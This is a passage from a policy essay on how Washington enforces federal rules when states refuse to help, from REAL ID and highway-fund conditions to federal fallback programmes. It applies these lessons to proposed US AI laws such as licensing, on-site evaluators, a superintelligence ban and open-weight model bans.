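A defender of the Act can point out that all 56 jurisdictions eventually won federal certification without the federal government having to commandeer them. Maine's legislature reversed itself in 2017, within months of the state losing its extension. The department's leverage grew as the number of holdouts shrank, because refusing the licences of one small state would strand far fewer people than refusing those of 46 jurisdictions. The states also accepted much of what the early opponents had feared. Papers, Please!, a civil liberties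 site, argues that a resident who chooses a noncompliant licence still ends up in the shared database, because a participating state has to supply information on all its licences.

A certified state can issue compliant cards, but its residents may not carry them. In 2024 all but five states also offered noncompliant cards, and some 110 million cards marked as noncompliant were in circulation. Washington state relied on a separate enhanced licence, designed for border crossings, which federal agencies accept as equivalent. In effect, most states settled for letting residents choose between the two kinds of card, and TSA settled for charging travellers who lacked acceptable ID.

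The Act changed what nearly every state does without suffering a constitutional defeat. It succeeded slowly, largely because its penalty would have hurt a great many travellers and the airlines along with any reluctant state. A less drastic penalty might have worked sooner. The building rules and the $45 fee were both modest, and officials were willing to impose them on schedule.

### What a delay would cost in AI

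The Act kept most of its value through the postponements because a secure licence issued in 2025 serves much the same purpose as one issued in 2008. An AI restriction might not keep its value through a similar delay. If Congress had regulated AI in 2009 and the rule had first taken effect in 2026, it would have been written before neural networks trained on graphics chips began the current boom in 2012. Even a twenty-month postponement, like the one DHS gave the states in 2011, would give developers time to release several generations of models.

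The harm from delayed enforcement would depend on the kind of restriction. A licence for large training runs could still apply to the next run after a delay, though not to models that developers had already finished. Delay would do more harm to a ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models, because anyone could download a model before the new deadline and keep it afterwards.

Congress could easily repeat the REAL ID design. Suppose it barred hospitals from using diagnostic AI unless their state had certified the tools to a federal standard. If thirty states had no certification office when the rule took effect, federal officials would have to switch off tools that doctors relied on or postpone the deadline, and they would probably postpone it. A state that opposed the rule could keep the tools in use by being one of the many that were not ready, without defeating the rule in court or openly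 refusing to comply.

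## Grants, federal fallback programmes and private lawsuits

Cannabis, sanctuary policies and REAL ID are the usual examples of states resisting Washington, and they make resistance look more effective than it generally is. Scholars and journalists write about them because the resistance lasted. States get much less attention when they give way within a year or two, or when their refusal changes little because federal officials do the job instead. In several less famous disputes, the national government used money to regain the states' help or found others to enforce its rules.

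### Buying cooperation: the drinking age

In 1984 only 23 states set the minimum age for buying alcohol at 21, and teenagers drove across state lines to drink where the age was lower. Congress told the transportation secretary to withhold part of a state's federal highway money if the state let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued.

The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against the state in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). It held that a spending condition must serve the general welfare, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require anything unconstitutional. Congress must state the condition clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting, and the offer may not be so large that "pressure turns into compulsion", as quoted in the excerpts in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole*.

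The justices disagreed about how closely the condition had to relate to the money. Chief Justice William Rehnquist found the connection obvious, since highways are meant for safe travel and uneven drinking ages encouraged young people to drink and drive. Justice O'Connor argued in dissent that Congress may insist on a safe highway but may not use highway money to change a state's rules on loosely related subjects. Otherwise, she wrote, Congress could regulate almost anything by arguing that people travel to it.

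The penalty for states that held out was small, at 5 per cent of their highway money, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *South Dakota v. Dole*, which quotes the Court's description of the law as "relatively mild encouragement". For South Dakota, that came to less than half of 1 per cent of the state budget. Every state had nevertheless adopted the higher age by 1988, although for years Louisiana banned people under 21 from buying alcohol without banning bars from selling it to them.

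Most of the public favoured the new drinking age, and a state could adopt it by amending one statute. Bars also needed state licences, so a state could enforce it without many extra police.

### When pressure becomes compulsion

In 2010 Congress made a much larger threat. The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for poorer people funded jointly by Washington and the states, to nearly all adults below a certain income. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, not only the money for the expansion. According to Dinan's account of *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, federal Medicaid money made up over 10 per cent of the overall budget in most states.

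Seven justices held in 2012 that this was coercive. Chief Justice John Roberts called the offer "a gun to the head", as quoted in KFF Health News' *Roberts Says Law’s Offer To States On Medicaid*. He added that Congress could attach conditions to the new money but could not punish a state that declined it by taking away its existing funding.

States could then refuse, and ten had still not expanded Medicaid by 2025, although the federal government offered to pay at least 90 per cent of the cost. The Court has never said where between the two cases compulsion begins. For a state with a budget of $100 billion, a threat to withhold $500 million would resemble the threat the Court accepted, and a threat to withhold $10 billion would resemble the one it rejected.

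### The 55 mph speed limit

To save fuel during the Arab oil embargo, Congress created a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. The transportation secretary could not approve federal highway projects in a state with a higher limit, and by March 1974 every state had complied. According to a Nevada Legislature committee record, a state highway official said in 1975 that he would like people to use as much petrol as possible because it brought in revenue. He still opposed a bill on the speed limit because the state could lose its highway funds.

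Congress later asked for a study of how well the limit was working. The Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984) found that in 37 states, more than half of drivers on roads with the limit exceeded it in 1983. Several legislatures had made speeding cheap. In Nevada, driving above the national limit but within the state's old one was an "energy-wasting" offence that cost $15, including court costs. Oklahoma kept minor violations off drivers' records, which prevented insurers from raising those drivers' premiums.

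The federal government had tried to tie highway money to drivers' actual speeds, not just to posted limits. Under a 1978 law, later amended, a state could lose up to 10 per cent of certain highway grants, or about 3 or 4 per cent of all its federal highway aid, if more than half of its drivers exceeded 55 mph. But the states collected the speed data, and federal officials let them adjust it.

California's method, which most states adopted, counted everyone driving above 60 but only half of those between 55 and 60. In 1980, 61.7 per cent of the state's drivers exceeded 55 and 27.4 per cent exceeded 60, so the adjusted figure was 27.4 plus half of 34.3, or about 44.5 per cent. The official reason was that some speedometers read low, so their owners did not know they were speeding. The Transportation Research Board pointed out that roughly as many read high, so the errors should have cancelled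 out. In 1982, Nevada cut its adjusted figure from 51.2 to exactly 50 per cent by reclassifying some rural roads as urban.

The penalty would also have taken money from state highway departments rather than from the state and local police, who had to write the tickets and had other priorities. Nationwide there was one state patrol officer on duty for every 190 miles of road covered by the limit. Drivers slowed down where states put more officers on the road, but they usually sped up again within a day or two of the patrols leaving.

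The limit still did some good. Average speeds on rural interstate highways fell from 65 mph in 1973 to 57.6 in 1974, and were still only 59.1 in 1983. The study estimated that the lower limit saved between 2,000 and 4,000 lives that year. Congress let states raise the limit on rural interstates in 1987 and repealed the national limit in 1995.

Federal officials could check a state's drinking age by reading its statute, but to judge how hard it enforced speed limits they had to rely on figures that the state produced and had a reason to improve. A grant that paid states to search for unlicensed AI models would have the same reporting problem, since a police force could report many searches without looking hard.

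### Southern schools and federal money

Southern school districts in the 1960s were far more hostile to federal policy than highway departments were. The Supreme Court held school segregation unconstitutional in 1954, but ten years later officials in most of the region had done almost nothing to end it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by anyone receiving federal money, and a 1965 education law created large new grants for schools with poor pupils.

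*Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2009) covers 916 districts in ten southern states. In the average district, the share of Black pupils attending a desegregated school rose quickly, from less than 1 per cent in 1964 to about 18 per cent in 1966. This used a generous definition, which counted any school with at least one pupil of each race. By 1966 federal officials had delayed or ended funding in more than a fifth of districts, so the threat to withhold it was real.

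Other pressures grew in the same years, including new voting rights for Black southerners and a greater risk of lawsuits. To isolate the effect of the grant money, Cascio and colleagues used the grant formula, which multiplied the number of poor children by half of the state's average spending per pupil. Two equally poor districts in different states could therefore have very different sums at risk. For each extra $100 per pupil at stake, in 2007 dollars, a district was about 8 percentage points less likely to stop at tokenism, meaning fewer than 2 per cent of Black pupils in desegregated schools. Most of the districts that went further because of the money reached only 2 to 6 per cent, roughly what the federal guidelines demanded.

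The researchers found no clear effect of larger grants on the average share of Black pupils in desegregated schools. Most of the rise to 18 per cent therefore probably came from other causes, or from the programme's existence rather than the size of the grant. They estimated that moving the average district beyond tokenism would have taken about $1,200 per pupil, or 72 per cent of what southern districts spent. The average grant at stake was $277.

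The grants did reduce judges' work, since districts with more federal money to lose in 1966 were less likely to be under a court order through 1970. But a determined state government could weaken the threat of losing that money. Alabama's governor, George Wallace, offered money to districts that gave up their federal grants.

### Conditions that Congress never wrote

Grants to sanctuary jurisdictions have raised a different legal problem because, in most of the recent disputes, the president or an agency added the condition without Congress's approval. In 2018, a federal appeals court rejected President Trump's first attempt to withhold the grants, holding that the executive branch could not do so "without congressional authorization" (CalMatters, 2018).

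Trump tried again in 2025 to withhold federal funds from sanctuary jurisdictions. In April Judge William Orrick in San Francisco, who had also ruled against him in 2017, barred the government from withholding federal funds from 16 cities and counties or adding conditions to the money. Roll Call's *Federal judge blocks US funding freeze for sanctuary jurisdictions* (2025) reported that he cited several constitutional grounds, including the separation of powers and the limits on federal spending. In August he extended the order to more places and blocked immigration conditions on two grant programmes, according to Michigan Public (2025).

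His order was vulnerable because it was broad. At a hearing in December 2025, two of the three appeals judges sounded sceptical, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Can’t Escape Sanctuary City Funding Fight, Judge Says*. Cities have done better when they challenged particular conditions. In August 2026 a divided panel of the same court largely upheld an order protecting housing and transport grants to dozens of local governments. Law360's *9th Circ. Panel Largely Upholds Block On Feds' Grant Terms* reported that the panel found the agencies had probably exceeded their authority by forbidding recipients to use the money to promote "illegal immigration" or "gender ideology". Santa Clara County and 74 other local bodies are plaintiffs in that lawsuit, and a separate order covers health grants, according to PublicCEO's *Santa Clara County and Broad Coalition Win Major Ninth Circuit Decision*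 (2026). San Francisco relies on about $325 million of those health grants (the City and County of San Francisco's *Ninth Circuit protects billions in federal funding to cities and counties*).

Judges have applied the same reasoning outside immigration. In September 2026 Judge Amir Ali stopped the Federal Emergency Management Agency from withholding a fifth of certain counterterrorism grants from places that refused to change how they ran elections. He wrote that Congress had created the programme to prevent and respond to terrorism (Klasfeld, 2026, *Trump can’t hold terror funds ‘hostage’ to coerce election reforms*). In November *Connecticut Blocks Immigration Conditions on Law Enforcement Funds* (CT Capitol Dispatch, 2026) reported that 23 states had won a similar case over police grants. *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases* (Somin, 2026) adds that some courts have also found the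 president's conditions unconstitutionally coercive.

These court losses matter less for a Congress that wants state help, because it could write a clear and modest grant condition itself. The federal government had stronger legal ground for cutting California's truck-inspection grants, because the statute behind them already requires states to enforce compatible safety rules. An administration acting without Congress has far less room, whether it wants to punish sanctuary cities or use broadband funds against state AI laws.

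### Letting Washington run the programme

Congress can also plan for refusal. Under a typical federal fallback, a statute sets a national standard and gives each state a deadline to submit a plan for meeting it. If the federal agency approves the plan, the state runs the programme, often with federal money. If the state submits nothing, or its plan is too weak, the agency runs the programme there. The Supreme Court has approved this kind of choice because a state that declines doesn't have to do anything. Rubenstein describes a stronger version in which a state that doesn't join also loses its own laws on the subject.

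Workplace safety has the longest record of states declining to enforce federal rules. Under a 1970 law, 21 states now inspect private workplaces themselves and 29 leave the job to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Those 29 states have a working system with the same rules, inspectors and fines, but inspectors are scarce. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, estimates that federal inspectors would need about 185 years to visit every workplace in their charge once. OSHA also does not cover state and local employees. Six of the 29 states have set up inspection schemes for them, which leaves 23 states where a city road crew has no OSHA protection.

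A state's refusal to enforce can be unpopular with its own voters. In 1987, Governor George Deukmejian of California stopped state inspections of private workplaces to save money, and federal inspectors took over. Unions and their allies argued that workers had lost protection, and in 1988 voters passed a measure that restored the state programme.

Some states accept a programme and then run it badly. In 1991 a fire at a chicken plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 people, many of them trapped behind locked doors. North Carolina ran its own safety programme, and its inspectors had not visited the plant in eleven years. After the fire, federal officials took back part of the work. A federal fallback therefore needs a way to take over from a state that has stopped making an effort, and the federal government must find staff to do the state's work.

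The Clean Air Act of 1970 gives the best example of a federal fallback overcoming a state's refusal. From January 2011, large new industrial plants needed air permits that covered greenhouse gases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first issued these permits itself in eight states, of which only Texas had refused outright to change its rules. Companies that wanted to build such plants in Texas had to apply to the EPA's office in Dallas, and they complained about delays. In 2013 the state legislature, with industry's support, told Texas regulators to take over the permitting. The EPA handed it to them the following year.

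A federal plan under the same Act failed badly in Los Angeles. California's plan in the early 1970s would not have met the federal smog standard in time, so the EPA had to propose its own. Its 1973 proposal included petrol rationing that would have cut summer driving by as much as 80 per cent. The proposal was widely seen as impractical, and the agency never enforced it. Congress later postponed the deadlines. In Texas the federal government dealt with a limited number of companies that could not lawfully build without its permit, while in Los Angeles it would have had to control millions of drivers.

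Health insurance exchanges, the websites where people compare and buy subsidised policies, had the largest number of refusals. The Affordable Care Act let each state build its own exchange or leave the work to the federal government. Thirty-four states left it all or part of the work in the first year, far more than Congress had expected. The Act offered states generous grants to build exchanges but set aside no money for a federal one.

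The federal website barely worked when it opened on 1 October 2013, and only six people enrolled that day. After two months of repairs it worked well enough for more than five million people to choose plans through it by the following spring. Oregon had wanted its own exchange but never got its website to enrol people online, so it moved to the federal one. Adding a state to an existing website costs little extra, whereas federal workplace inspection needs more inspectors for each state added.

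Opponents then seized on a clause that offered subsidies to people who bought insurance through an exchange "established by the State", which seemed to exclude residents of the 34 states. Without subsidies the fallback would have collapsed there, so careless drafting could have given those states a veto that Congress did not intend. The Supreme Court upheld the subsidies by six votes to three in *King v. Burwell* (2015), reading the clause in the context of the whole law.

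### Enforcers outside the state government

Grants and federal fallback programmes depend on officials to carry them out. Congress can also let private people enforce a federal rule by giving them a right to sue, and a governor cannot order them to stop.

School desegregation shows how much the effect of private lawsuits depends on what courts order and who pays. After 1954, Black families and civil rights lawyers had to sue district by district, and by 1964 this had achieved almost nothing in most places. Lawsuits cost money, and families who brought them risked losing their jobs. In 1968 the Supreme Court required plans that would work immediately. Later court orders brought far more integration than the grants had, and eventually covered about half of southern districts. By then the federal government was also suing, which relieved families of some of the burden.

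The standing requirement that defeated the federal suits against Boston and four New Jersey cities also limits private plaintiffs in federal court. Congress cannot create the necessary injury just by passing a law. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages for the false reports, because the agency had sent their reports to businesses. The majority found that the agency's violation of the law had not harmed the others. State courts need not follow this standing rule, and they generally may not refuse to hear federal claims.

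Willing state attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, can also sue if Congress lets them. Rubenstein notes that many federal consumer and environmental laws already allow this. He adds that if an industry has captured one level of government, the other may still act. In 2019 New York's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission reached a $170 million settlement with Google over YouTube's collection of children's data, of which $34 million went to New York. YouTube changed its treatment of children's videos everywhere, so families in states that had done nothing also benefited.

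Protection varies more from state to state when the defendant is local, because attorneys general usually sue for their own residents, and one who opposes a federal rule will not use it. If the federal government tolerates violations, attorneys general cannot sue to make it act and would have to sue the violators instead. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Texas* (2023) that states had no standing to make the federal government arrest more immigrants.

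Rewards for whistleblowers address the problem of finding violations, which lawsuits leave unsolved. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since it began in 2011, including $279 million to one person in 2023.

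The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers. Whistleblowers filed 979 such suits in the 2024 fiscal year. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that they have standing, because the government in effect transfers part of its own claim to them. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that these suits are unconstitutional because private people may not exercise so much federal power, but other courts have disagreed.

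### What an AI statute would have to contain

Each tool would require its own clauses in an AI statute, and none of them covers all four enforcement steps equally well.

| Tool | What Congress would have to write | Steps it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | A clear condition, related money and results that federal staff can check | All four, if the state accepts and makes an effort |
| Federal fallback | A deadline, a federal agency with inspectors and a budget, and power to enter premises | All four, with weak detection unless firms must apply for permission |
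| Private suits | A right to sue, fixed damages and payment of winners' legal fees | Evidence, stopping the conduct, punishment |
| State attorneys general | Authority to sue under the federal law and demand documents | Evidence, stopping the conduct, punishment |
| Whistleblower rewards | A share of fines, protection from dismissal and limits on secrecy agreements | Detection and evidence |

To use grants, Congress would have to attach its conditions to money related to AI. Highway funds would be a poor choice because they are much less closely related to AI than to drunk driving. Police grants might work for a ban on using AI for fraud. A new grant for AI inspectors would be safest, and Rubenstein suggests paying for safety testing by states and cities. A state could still decline the money, as ten did with the Medicaid expansion. Rubenstein also criticises the Trump administration's 2025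 plan to restrict AI-related funds for states with "burdensome" AI rules, partly because the plan never defined "burdensome". Congress would have to say exactly what a state must do, such as reporting every large data centre it approves.

A federal fallback suits rules that require companies to get permission, as they did in Texas. If Congress required approval before a model's release, a developer in an unwilling state would apply directly to the federal agency, which would learn of the model from the application. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that the federal government is also better placed than the states to recruit people who can judge the most capable models. Congress might therefore have the federal agency regulate developers in every state and let states enforce only the rules on the use of AI, where state regulators already know the hospitals or insurers involved.

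Private plaintiffs would struggle to detect a breach. A company can train a model without telling outsiders, and a plaintiff usually has to describe the violation in some detail before a judge will order the defendant to hand over documents. An unlicensed training run may also not have injured anyone yet. The most promising plaintiff might be a rival developer that had obeyed the rule. It would have the money and expertise to sue, and it could claim lost sales if it had waited months for approval while a competitor released an unapproved model.

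Employees are more likely to know about an unlicensed training run. Rewarding them for reporting it would require protection against secrecy agreements. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had made staff sign agreements giving up their right to whistleblower payments. The SEC's programme covers breaches of securities law, so an employee who reported an unlicensed training run would usually get nothing from it. An AI statute would need a separate fund and a confidential reporting office.

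Rewards would then be more useful where fines were larger. A reward of 10 to 30 per cent of a $500 million fine is $50 million to $150 million, enough to make up for a lost career. If someone were fined $5,000 for keeping a banned model at home, the reward would be only $500 to $1,500, and there may be no employee or colleague who knows about the model. Congress would also have to make the offence punishable by a fine, because a shutdown order alone would raise no money to share.

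## Which AI restrictions would need state and local help

Congress would need such tools only for restrictions that depend on the states, and current proposals vary widely in how much they do. Two would put a small number of AI developers under close federal supervision, and another would ban superintelligence outright. A 2025 law already forbids publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A ban on holding or running certain open-weight models remains mostly hypothetical, though a 2025 proposal about Chinese AI came close to one.

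The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again, so the enforcement clauses may change.

### Licences and resident evaluators

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its developer could release it. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill relies on outside auditors, called independent verification organisations, to examine the models.

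The federal government could enforce a rule requiring approval before a model's release without help from state officers. A developer that skipped approval could not sell its model to the public in secret, and the regulator would get its other evidence from the application and the auditors' findings. The regulator could stop a release by refusing permission, and if a company went ahead anyway, federal lawyers could take it to federal court.

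The Trump administration already does something similar without a statute. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. No state took part in the decision. But companies can find it hard to tell what the government expects. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that the administration had not published its framework, which leaves unclear even which models it covers.

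Limits on frontier training would apply to few companies, since probably no more than a couple of dozen in the world could pay for a training run at the frontier. Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a bill with no binding federal safety standards, it would matter little if states stayed out. The July version covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Each violation could cost $1 million per day. The US Attorney General would enforce the Act along with any state attorney general who opted in. If none did, the US Attorney General would still have full power to sue the handful of companies covered.

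An earlier House draft set the penalty at $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A developer that ignored a duty for 90 days would have owed $1 million under that draft and up to $90 million under the July bill's daily rate. The July bill went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Trahan has since revised it.

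The number of qualified federal staff limits these rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes a similar criticism of the July bill. An underfunded office could make a licence requirement as ineffective as a hostile governor could make a drug law, but a governor could not help or hinder the office.

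The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, Hashim and colleagues report. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed, but the sponsors were still asking for comments.

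The main gap in a rule that covers only release is internal use. A company can use a new model in its own research for months before any customer sees it, and an outside regulator may not know the model exists. On-site evaluators could find it and collect the evidence at the same time. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set amount of human oversight. Checking these limits would require training records, which state police are no more likely to obtain than anyone else outside the company.

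The bill would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and it provides for civil penalties. The power to issue emergency stop orders would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until the summer of 2028. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people.

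Other bills would require companies to act themselves. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days after discovering dangerous activity to report it to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow a model, and would require those companies to build the means to do so in advance, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A dishonest company might not report dangerous activity, but state police would be poorly placed to discover it.

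### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public, and the bill has not become law. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban would also cover any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

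A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Advanced AI development would pause until the agency had rules and a review process. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

Detection is harder here than under a licence, because violators would not apply for permission. The agency would have to look for large purchases of chips, heavy electricity use and employees willing to talk. During a general pause, though, any large training run would be suspicious, and the agency would not have to show what the finished model could do. If it found a violation, the other three steps would involve one company, a few buildings and a few executives. The FBI and federal prosecutors handle cases of that size without much state help.

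The number of regulated parties depends on how a ban defines the AI it covers. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published by the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that Sanders' bill would reach existing systems, partly because it also bans models with listed "precursor" traits. If courts agreed, the words "develop or deploy" could cover every business that ran such a model. The clause about easy modification creates a similar problem. If a developer published an open-weight model that a skilled user could upgrade past the legal limit, a rule written for a few laboratories would apply to everyone who ran a copy.

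The federal agency would have more places to watch as costs fall. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls 64-fold in four years, so a result that takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 1.6 × 10^24. Many more companies and universities could afford that.

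### A ban on keeping certain models

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed banning imports of Chinese AI technology, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Critics said the bill would make it a crime to download DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. The bill has not become law. A broader ban would forbid people to possess or run any open-weight model that the government considered too dangerous.

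A ban like that could easily cover millions of people if it applied to a popular family of models. Meta said in March 2025 that its open-weight Llama models had been downloaded a billion times, though the number of people with a copy is much smaller because many users downloaded several versions and software downloads copies automatically. The government could order American websites to stop offering the files, which would make new copies harder to get but wouldn't remove the copies people already had.

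Someone who runs a model at home shows almost no outward sign of it. The computer needs no internet connection, and the owner can pass the model's files to a friend on a portable drive. Investigators might get an address from a download site's logs, but they would still need a warrant to search the house, and the person might have moved the files elsewhere.

The closest comparison is the law against possessing child sexual abuse images, which are also illegal files on private devices. Online companies must report such images when they learn of them, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children passes the reports to police. Sixty-one regional task forces, made up largely of state and local officers, handle much of the follow-up and make more than 10,000 arrests a year. Federal courts sentence about 1,400 people a year for child pornography offences. So even where almost everyone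 supports the ban and every state has its own, local police do much of the enforcement.

Enforcing a ban on AI models would be harder still. Companies can recognise a known file on their servers by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. A user could get past a simple fingerprint check by changing a few of the model's parameters, which would hardly affect how it worked.

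### A ban on sexual images of real people

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025. It was the only enacted measure listed that December in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). The Act forbids knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether they are photographs or computer-made fakes. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act mainly punishes publishing an image or threatening to, not making it in private, so the government does not have to look inside people's computers to enforce it.

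Websites and apps that host users' posts must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that duty, which took effect in May 2026. The victim detects the violation and the platform's records supply the evidence, so a state's refusal to help would barely affect enforcement of this part of the Act.

Victims often go to a school or the local police, and someone has to trace an anonymous account and search a phone to find the person who posted the image. Many offenders are teenagers, and federal prosecutors can usually bring a juvenile to federal court only if the state cannot or will not take the case, the state lacks suitable programmes, or the crime is serious and the federal government has a substantial interest in it. A state's refusal would make it legally easier for federal prosecutors to step in, but they would still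 need time to take on the cases.

States are also unlikely to withdraw completely, because many have their own laws against such images. A state would have to repeal its own law for noncooperation to have its full effect.

Other bans on uses would get less help from state law. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, which Steptoe's August 2026 tracker lists as introduced, would ban digital impersonation with intent to defraud and provides for cooperation with foreign police. State officers can't reach scammers abroad in any case. If a federal ban covered a use that a state welcomed, such as AI tutoring in its schools, the state's own employees might be the ones breaking it.

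### Who would take each step

The table treats the platforms and the people covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act separately, because the enforcers differ.

| Restriction | Regulated parties | Detection | Evidence | Stopping the conduct | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A few developers | Application or public release | Outside auditors | Federal refusal | Federal court |
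| Evaluators inside companies | A few developers | Federal staff on site | The same staff | Commerce Department order | Federal civil penalties |
| Superintelligence ban | A few developers, later more | New federal agency and insiders | Agency and FBI | Agency supervises destruction | Federal prosecutors |
| Ban on holding a model | Possibly millions of people | Mostly chance finds by local police | Searches of private devices | Seizure, one device at a time | Mostly state courts, if the state has an offence |
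| Sexual images: platforms | Websites and apps | Victims | Platform records | Platform deletes the image | FTC |
| Sexual images: people who post | Anyone with a phone | Victims | Mostly local police | Arrest or court order | Mostly state courts |

### What states and cities hold

Police are the one state resource that a federal enforcer could not readily replace, and that holds only for rules that apply to large numbers of individuals. A federal agency visiting ten developers can bring its own officers.

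Cities and counties decide where companies may build data centres, and investigators can learn a good deal from local files. In July 2025 the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, an air permit for 15 gas turbines at its Memphis data centre. Anyone could use the turbines' output to estimate how much computing the site could support. The files are convenient, but federal officials can also get the information from the company or look at satellite pictures.

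Congress also does not need local help to stop data centre construction. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt new data centres until Congress passes laws that protect the public from AI. If it passed, a county could still issue permits, but a builder who used one would be breaking federal law. Local people would have a larger role under the later laws, which would have to let residents approve or reject projects in their communities, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The Energy Department would collect data on AI data centres, so the federal government would not depend on counties for it.

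Electricity records are more useful, and an investigator can roughly estimate the load to look for. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations over 90 days would therefore need about 32,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. A company with its own generators could avoid the grid, though it would need fuel and probably an air permit. Congress can get meter data directly from the utilities, so state help with these records would be convenient but not necessary.

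The same records would not help police find someone running an AI model at home. Police have found indoor cannabis farms through high electricity bills, but a desktop computer running a model uses less power than an electric heater.

Public universities employ people who could test advanced models, and a state could forbid its universities to lend these staff to a federal regulator. The regulator would then have to recruit from private universities, from federal laboratories, or from AI companies, where salaries are much higher. This would inconvenience the regulator, especially if many states did it, but it would need only a small number of people.

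State business registries record who formed a company but often not who owns it. The Treasury stopped collecting ownership details from American companies in March 2025. The FRONTIER Act would fill this gap for large developers by listing them in a public federal registry and requiring them to disclose their owners, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The registries matter more for Sanders and Casar's "corporate death penalty". The phrase usually means cancelling a company's charter, and states issue nearly all charters. Many AI developers are Delaware corporations, and Delaware's attorney general helped review OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. If the bill relied on Delaware to dissolve a company, Delaware could decline. Congress could avoid this by letting a federal court order the company to stop operating and sell its assets, even if the state still listed the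 company.

### An invented example: 200 federal officers

Suppose a federal agency has to enforce a ban on possessing a certain AI model, and 1,000,000 people have illegal copies. If the agency has 200 enforcement staff who can each handle 10 cases a year, it can handle 2,000 cases a year. Even if each case concerns a different person, the agency would reach only 0.2 per cent of them a year.

If state and local police handle another 198,000 cases, the total rises to 200,000 and a given user's chance of facing a case rises to 20 per cent. The federal share of cases is then 1 per cent, close to the federal share of marijuana arrests in 2007.

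If states with half of the users then withdraw, the remaining states handle 99,000 cases and federal staff handle 2,000, so the national rate falls to 10.1 per cent. If federal staff divide their time evenly between the two groups of states, users in the cooperating states still face a 20 per cent risk, while the risk in the withdrawing states returns to 0.2 per cent. Moving all 200 federal officers into the withdrawing states would raise the risk there only to 0.4 per cent.

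To restore the 20 per cent rate in those states, the agency would need to handle 100,000 cases there, which would take 10,000 officers. Even if Congress funded the officers, that many cases would overwhelm the federal courts, which sentence a little over 60,000 people a year for all federal crimes.

The same 200 people could instead supervise 10 licensed developers. That would be 20 people for each company, whatever the states did. Twenty might still be too few for a company with thousands of researchers, but more state police would not solve that problem.

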